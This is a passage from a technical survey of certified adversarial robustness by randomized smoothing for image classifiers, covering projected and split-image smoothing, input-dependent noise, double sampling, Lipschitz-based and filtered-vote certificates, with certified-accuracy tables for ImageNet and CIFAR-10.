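Blum and colleagues suggest getting around their theorem by reducing the dimension of images before smoothing. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi, 2023) does this with principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the training images vary most. On CIFAR-10, the method keeps 450 of 3,072 directions, adds Gaussian noise to an image's coordinates along them, rebuilds an image from the noisy coordinates and classifies it.

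If the vote gives a radius R in the 450 coordinates, the label stays the same under any change whose projection onto the kept directions has length at most R. Changes along the other 2,622 directions can be of any size, because the classifier discards them. A standard certificate could not cover such changes, since it has to hold for base classifiers that use those directions.

Pfrommer and colleagues measure the gain by the volume of the certified region within the cube of possible images. On CIFAR-10 the median volume is 10⁻³¹⁷⁵, compared with 10⁻⁴³⁷⁷ for standard smoothing, while accuracy falls from 87.8% to 85.8%. In 3,072 dimensions, this improvement of 1,202 orders of magnitude is equivalent to increasing a ball's radius only 2.5 times.

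The gain is also entirely in the discarded directions. Within the kept directions, the certified radii are similar to those of standard smoothing, so an attacker who stays there needs about as small an ℓ2 change as before. The ℓ∞ radius is unlikely to improve much either. Overall brightness is one of the main ways photographs differ, so an attack that brightens every pixel should pass through the projection almost unchanged.

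The discarded directions matter for security. Pfrommer and colleagues attacked an unprotected network using only low-variance directions, and needed about four times the ℓ∞ budget of an ordinary attack to match its success rate. Projected smoothing is immune to such attacks if it discards those directions. They tested it on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. For ImageNet, their volume calculation needed more memory than they had, but it is still easy to check whether the certificate covers a particular change.

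Xia and colleagues keep every pixel but divide the image into two halves. Each half takes one diagonal of every 2 × 2 square of pixels, so both resemble the original at lower resolution. A separate classifier labels noisy copies of each half, and the system adds the two sets of vote probabilities. If the winning label has probability at least pl in one half and pr in the other, the certified ℓ2 radius is

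(σ/√2) (Φ⁻¹(pl) + Φ⁻¹(pr)).

To change the label, an attacker must alter the two halves by ℓ2 lengths that add up to at least σ(Φ⁻¹(pl) + Φ⁻¹(pr)). The shortest such change splits this total equally between the halves, so by Pythagoras its length is the total divided by √2. This length is the certified radius, and when pl and pr are equal, it is √2 times the standard radius at the same σ. The proof does not assume that neighbouring pixels are similar, but the method needs that similarity for accuracy, because each classifier receives only half the image.

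The averaging argument suggests that much of this gain is only apparent. If neighbouring pixels were identical, half of them with noise σ would carry as much information as all of them with noise √2σ. Standard smoothing at √2σ would then have the same vote probabilities and radius. Any real improvement has to come from something else, such as combining two classifiers.

Xia and colleagues did measure an improvement on ImageNet. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, they certified 58.4% of images, compared with 54.0% for standard smoothing, when they trained the classifiers for both methods to give consistent outputs under noise. They tested every hundredth image, about 500 in all, so the difference is about 22 images.

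With a diffusion model as denoiser, they report a larger gain, from 46.2% to 53.4%. This version recombines the noisy halves before denoising, so each classifier's input depends on both halves, which their theorem does not allow. They reason that an attack aimed at the classifier has little influence on the denoiser. This assumption is plausible, but relying on it leaves these figures without a full guarantee.

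### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

The next table shows how certified accuracy on ImageNet, in percent, has risen since 2019. The second column converts each ℓ2 radius to ℓ∞. The column for Xia and colleagues gives their 2024 results with consistency training, and the last column gives results for the diffusion-based system that Sun and colleagues tested in 2025 at σ = 0.5 and 1.0. Each accuracy is the best over the noise levels reported.

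| ℓ2 radius | ℓ∞ radius | Cohen and colleagues | Xia and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33/255 | 49 | 58.4 | 64.4 |
| 1.0 | 0.66/255 | 37 | 44.1 | 52.4 |
| 1.5 | 0.99/255 | 29 | 36.6 | 34.8 |
| 2.0 | 1.31/255 | 19 | 29.0 | 24.0 |

Sun and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies per image and the others used 100,000, which puts the last column at a disadvantage at large radii. Certified accuracy at the two smaller radii rose by about 15 percentage points in six years. These systems remain weak for ℓ∞, certifying little more than a third of images against a change of one intensity step at every pixel. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 corresponds to an ℓ2 radius of 12.2, six times the largest radius in the table.

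Lin and colleagues report higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with close to a tenth of the computation per image. Their method treats the network's response to noise as approximately linear, derives a distribution of class probabilities from this approximation, and samples from that distribution to bound p1, instead of running the network on thousands of noisy copies.

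The confidence interval accounts for sampling error, but not for the difference between the linear approximation and the real network. The approximation assumes small noise, but the noise vectors used on ImageNet are very long. Lin and colleagues offer a separate theoretical justification for their certificates, and their results are comparable with those in the table only if that justification holds at these noise levels.

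As Cullen and colleagues argue in their 2025 position paper, a valid certificate does not make a system secure, because the system can also certify an image that an attacker has already altered. Certified accuracy is only a lower bound on how often the smoothed classifier stays correct when an attacker starts from clean test images and keeps within the stated budget.

An attacker can also make the system abstain without changing the smoothed classifier's label. Cohen and colleagues point out that a change just inside the certified radius can push the winning label's probability down to barely above one half. The sampling procedure can then no longer identify that label with confidence, so the system often abstains.

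## Can noise fitted to the input, or more knowledge of the classifier, lift the limits?

A defender can try to get past the impossibility theorems by varying the noise from image to image, or by measuring more about the base classifier than its vote probabilities. Kumar and colleagues recommended the first approach, but the theorem in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* already covers it, at least for votes near one half. Fitting the noise to the image can still improve the trade-off between accuracy and radius.

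### Noise that varies between images

Images far from any decision boundary keep their labels under heavy noise, which gives them large certified radii, but images near a boundary may need light noise to be labelled correctly. A single noise level σ for all images is therefore a compromise, and a function σ(x) that adapts to each image seems better.

Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) proved that σ(x) can vary only slightly within a certified region when the dimension d is large. If the smoothed classifier uses σ₀ at the original image and a smaller σ₁ at the attacked one, the worst-case base classifier has a spherical decision boundary instead of a flat one, because the length of a noise vector indicates which σ produced it. A Gaussian noise vector has a length close to σ√d, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7σ. On an ImageNet image of 256 by 256 pixels, lowering σ by 1% shortens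 the typical noise vector by about six standard deviations. A base classifier that labels noisy copies by their distance from the original image can therefore label almost all copies of one image differently from those of the other, even if the two images are almost identical.

At p1 = 0.999, no standard certificate exists if σ₁/σ₀ is below 0.953 on CIFAR-10 or 0.994 on ImageNet. These thresholds apply to attacks of almost zero length, and longer attacks require σ₁ to be even closer to σ₀. If σ also grows as √d to preserve the ℓ∞ radius, Súkeník and colleagues find that the relative difference in σ between two typical test images must shrink as 1/√d, so in high dimensions every image receives nearly the same noise.

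Sun and colleagues avoid this restriction by keeping σ constant within each certified region and letting it change freely elsewhere. They call their method Dual Randomized Smoothing, but it is unrelated to the method of the same name by Xia and colleagues, which splits the image in two. It works in two stages:

1. A smoothed classifier with a fixed noise level chooses σ for the image from a short list. Its certificate gives a radius within which the choice cannot change.
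2. A second smoothed classifier labels the image with the chosen σ, which gives a radius for the label.

The method certifies the smaller of the two radii. Each stage receives half of the permitted error probability, which has little effect on the radius. Keeping σ locally constant is enough to escape the earlier restriction, because every image inside the region receives the same noise and the theorem of Cohen and colleagues applies there unchanged. Sun and colleagues instead credit their escape to a proof based on how fast the vote can change. Some earlier methods also kept σ locally constant, but they stored a region around each test image, so their answers depended on which images had come before.

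On CIFAR-10, the two-stage method improved certified accuracy over earlier input-dependent methods by a relative 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% at ℓ2 radii of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. On ImageNet, the reported gains were 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. Inference takes about 60% more computation than standard smoothing.

These gains do not change how the radius depends on dimension. Each image's ℓ2 radius is still at most σΦ⁻¹(p1) for some σ on the list, and converting it to an ℓ∞ radius still means dividing by √d. Very large values of σ would also make the first stage's task harder, because it must process every image under noise at least as strong as the strongest on the list. Otherwise, its radius could limit the final one.

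### What the standard certificate misses

Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, argue that the limits are a by-product of current certificates, not a property of smoothing itself. They compare certificates with a benchmark they call the perfect certificate. For an image x and a radius ε, it is the lowest probability that the winning label really has anywhere within the radius:

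PC(x, ε) = min over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of P(base classifier gives the winning label at x + δ + η),

where η is the noise. Computing it requires complete knowledge of the base classifier. The standard certificate also takes the minimum over every other base classifier with the same vote at x, so it can only be lower. The difference between the two is its shortfall.

Ettedgui and colleagues show how large the shortfall can be with an example in which the noise is uniform over a ball of radius r. Their base classifier gives the losing label inside a cone whose tip is at x, and the winning label everywhere else. The best attack moves the image along the axis of the cone. If the cone is very narrow, the winning label loses almost none of its vote, and the perfect certificate is close to 1. But the noise around x never leaves its ball, so the vote gives no information about labels outside it. The standard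 certificate therefore has to cover the worst case, in which shifting the ball adds only points with the losing label and removes only points with the winning label. However narrow the cone is, the standard certificate is at most the fraction of their volume that the two balls share.

For fixed r and ε, that share tends to zero as d grows, so the shortfall tends to 1. With ε = r/10, the shortfall is about 0.39 in 100 dimensions and 0.994 in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10.

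Two features of the example exaggerate the effect of dimension. First, it holds r fixed, so the noise at each pixel shrinks as 1/√d. If the noise per pixel is constant instead, a shift of one standard deviation leaves a shortfall of about 0.38 in any high dimension. Second, the extreme case depends on noise that is confined to a ball. Gaussian noise can move an input to any point, and if a label had probability 1 under it, the standard certificate would cover every radius. The example proves that a standard certificate can miss nearly all of a classifier's robustness, but it does not measure the loss for Gaussian smoothing.

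Ettedgui and colleagues also looked for shortfalls in real networks. In three CIFAR-10 models trained with uniform noise of radius 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, they compared the winning label's probability at the training radius with its probability at a radius 0.05 larger. The probability rose for nearly half of the correctly classified images. They reason that the worst-case classifier gives the winning label only inside the original ball, so the label's probability must fall as the ball grows. A rise would therefore prove that the standard certificate is too low.

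This argument has a gap, because the probability of the winning label can rise in a slightly larger ball even when the standard certificate is exact. The certificate depends only on labels inside the original and shifted balls, so a worst-case classifier may give the winning label everywhere outside both. In high dimensions, that outside region contains nearly all the volume of the larger ball. Real networks probably do have shortfalls, but the test does not establish how often they occur.

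The paper's constructive part separates the noise that defines the smoothed classifier from the noise used to study the base classifier. A defender can probe the base classifier with several extra noise distributions and take the minimum only over classifiers that match all the responses. Accuracy does not fall, because the smoothing noise stays the same, and with exact probabilities each extra distribution can raise the certificate but never lower it.

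With enough distributions, this certificate comes as close as desired to the perfect one. The proof divides the space around the image into small cubes and uses uniform noise on each cube to find those where the base classifier always gives the winning label. Adding up these cubes gives a lower bound that improves as they shrink. But the number of cubes grows exponentially with d, and ten divisions along each axis would mean 10³⁰⁷² cubes for CIFAR-10. If the defender knows that the boundary is a cone with its tip at x, two balls of different sizes are enough to determine its angle, but nobody knows this much about the boundary of an image classifier. Ettedgui and colleagues leave the implementation to future work because finding the worst-case classifier for several distributions is a hard optimization problem.

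### Sampling from a second distribution

*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* puts this idea into practice with one extra distribution. In its simplest form, this second distribution is the smoothing noise restricted to vectors no longer than some length T. Let q1 be the probability that the base classifier gives the winning label under this shorter noise. A network is usually more accurate close to the original image, so q1 is often higher than p1.

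The certificate then comes from a constrained optimization. Let f(η) be the probability that the base classifier gives the winning label at x + η, let P be the smoothing distribution and let Q be the second one. For a given attack δ, the method solves

minimize E_P[f(η + δ)] subject to E_P[f(η)] = p1, E_Q[f(η)] = q1 and 0 ≤ f ≤ 1.

The minimum is the lowest vote that any base classifier consistent with both measurements could give the winning label after the attack. If it exceeds one half, the label is safe. Without the constraint on q1, the problem reduces to the standard certificate. With it, the unknown is a function on d-dimensional space, but an equivalent dual problem has only two unknown numbers. The noise is symmetric in all directions, so only the length of δ matters, and a search finds the largest safe length. On ImageNet this takes about 3 seconds per image, while sampling takes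 around 200.

For growth with dimension, the method needs a concentration assumption: the base classifier must give the correct label for essentially every noise vector no longer than T. The length T is set so that a fixed share of ordinary Gaussian noise, such as half, is shorter. In high dimensions T is then close to σ√d. Under this assumption q1 is exactly 1, and for large enough d the certified ℓ2 radius is at least

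0.02σ√d.

Dividing the ℓ2 radius by √d gives an ℓ∞ radius of 0.02σ at any image size. For ImageNet at σ = 0.5, the ℓ2 radius is 3.9 and the ℓ∞ radius is about 2.5/255. This ℓ2 radius is more than three times what ordinary Gaussian smoothing certifies at p1 = 0.99. The explicit estimates in the proof hold at ImageNet's dimension if T covers at least about 13% of Gaussian noise, but CIFAR-10's dimension is too small.

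The proof also needs a special smoothing distribution, a generalized Gaussian whose density is proportional to

‖η‖₂^(−2k) exp(−‖η‖₂²/(2s²)),

with k just below d/2 and s set so that the mean squared length is still σ²d. (This is a different family from the generalized Gaussian noise that Kumar and colleagues studied.) In high dimensions, a noise vector is almost perpendicular to the attack, so by Pythagoras the attack adds about ‖δ‖₂² to its squared length. Ordinary Gaussian vectors nearly all have lengths close to σ√d, so an attack whose length grows as √d eventually pushes most of them out of the ball where the base classifier is known to be right. Under the generalized distribution, lengths vary widely, and slightly more than half of the vectors have a squared length below 98% of the mean. These vectors stay inside the ball after the attack, and the correct label keeps its majority.

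This does not contradict the impossibility theorems, which limit only standard certificates. A measured q1 of 1 rules out the classifiers used in their proofs. For example, a flat boundary a few σ from the image would cut through the ball and cause errors inside it.

The same paper proves that the assumption is not enough with ordinary Gaussian noise. If the base classifier is right everywhere inside the ball and wrong everywhere outside it, the smoothed label changes within a distance of c√d, for any constant c > 0, once d is large. No certificate can guarantee a larger radius for that classifier, however much information it uses. Some smoothed classifiers are as fragile as the theorems allow, so the limits do not come only from current certificates.

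### The obstacle of sampling

Sampling cannot verify that q1 is exactly 1. If all 50,000 copies agree, the lower bound on q1 at the confidence level used is 0.99985. A flat boundary could still lie only a little over 3σ from the image, because very few noise vectors would cross it. If the image were moved to that boundary, the winning label would lose its majority. A certificate based on these samples therefore cannot extend beyond a few σ, whatever d is.

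Certifying the theoretical radius of 3.9 on ImageNet at σ = 0.5 would require enough samples to rule out a flat boundary 7.8σ away. Fewer than one in 10¹⁴ noise vectors reach that far, so by a rough calculation, more than 10¹⁵ noisy copies would be needed, all classified the same way. The √d growth also disappears quickly in the simulations of *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, which allow for sampling error, although the radius stays above the standard radius and rises with the number of samples.

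The paper's experiments show consistent but modest gains. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, in percent, for networks trained to give consistent outputs under noise. Both rows use generalized Gaussian noise and 100,000 copies in total, which double sampling splits evenly between the two distributions.

| ℓ2 radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard certificate | 49.8 | 36.8 | 25.6 | 19.1 | 8.5 |
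| Double sampling | 52.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 22.6 | 10.4 |

The comparison leaves out the strongest alternative, ordinary Gaussian noise with a standard certificate and good training, which gave similar or slightly higher accuracy than double sampling with its preferred noise. The paper suggests that training designed for double sampling might change this, since existing training methods all target the standard certificate.

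Gupta, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *[Re] Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, repeated the experiments on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten-digit images. Their CIFAR-10 results came within 1.7% of the published figures. With ordinary Gaussian noise, double sampling did no better than the standard certificate and often slightly worse, since it divides its samples between two estimates. For consistency-trained networks at σ = 0.5, the average certified radius was 0.681 with ordinary noise and a standard certificate, but 0.610 with generalized noise and double sampling. Using more than about 10,000 samples brought little further gain. Gupta and colleagues lacked the computing power for ImageNet, so their work does not test growth at high dimension.

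In 2024, Shu and colleagues proved the same √d growth with a better constant for another family of noise. A better constant makes the guaranteed radius larger but also harder to confirm from samples.

### Gradients, Lipschitz bounds and filtered votes

A certificate can also use the gradient of the vote, which measures how fast the winning label's probability changes as the image moves. For a given p1, a flat boundary produces the steepest possible gradient under Gaussian noise. If the measured gradient is less steep, the worst case is no longer a flat boundary and the certified radius increases. According to Ettedgui and colleagues, Mohapatra and colleagues showed in 2020 that all the derivatives of the vote at one point are enough to reconstruct the Gaussian-smoothed classifier everywhere. In practice, even the first derivatives take a lot of computation to estimate, and *Double Sampling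 Randomized Smoothing* describes the gains as marginal.

Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, drop the assumption that the base classifier can be any function. Their certificate uses the classifier's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of ℓ2 distance. Networks trained on noisy images tend to be smooth in this sense near their inputs, so relying on this constant is reasonable. However, a proven bound on it is hard to obtain, because computing the exact constant of a neural network is NP-hard and multiplying bounds for the separate layers can greatly overestimate it. An ℓ2 Lipschitz bound also does not remove the dependence on dimension, because certifying a fixed ℓ∞ radius from that bound alone would require a constant that shrinks as 1/√d.

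Delattre and colleagues also improve the method of estimating p2 separately instead of setting it to one minus p1. A separate estimate can certify an image even when p1 is below one half, but on ImageNet it normally requires dividing the permitted error probability among 1,000 classes. Their procedure groups the rarely chosen classes together, so it needs fewer simultaneous bounds. This tightens the estimates without changing the radius that exact probabilities would give.

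Khilji and colleagues proved in 2026 that when noisy copies are filtered, vote shares alone guarantee no positive radius. For any winning share between one half and 1, and any distance, however small, some filter produces that share among the retained copies at an image whose label changes within that distance. Their construction keeps only noisy copies in two distant tails, one for each label, and places the image almost midway between them. A tiny step towards one tail greatly changes the ratio of the tails' probabilities, so an image can have a large majority for one label and still be very close to the boundary.

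The joint probabilities that a noisy sample is kept and given each label restore the guarantee without extra runs of the network, but heavy filtering makes these probabilities small and the radius short. Knowing the filter's shape can recover some of the lost radius. If the retained region is convex, the ordinary formula is valid for the filtered vote. For some other shapes, a proven bound on the spread of the retained noise gives a valid radius. In one example with σ = 1 and a label boundary 0.1 away, the joint probabilities certify a radius of 0.041 and the bound on spread certifies 0.095, while the ordinary formula wrongly gives 0.119.
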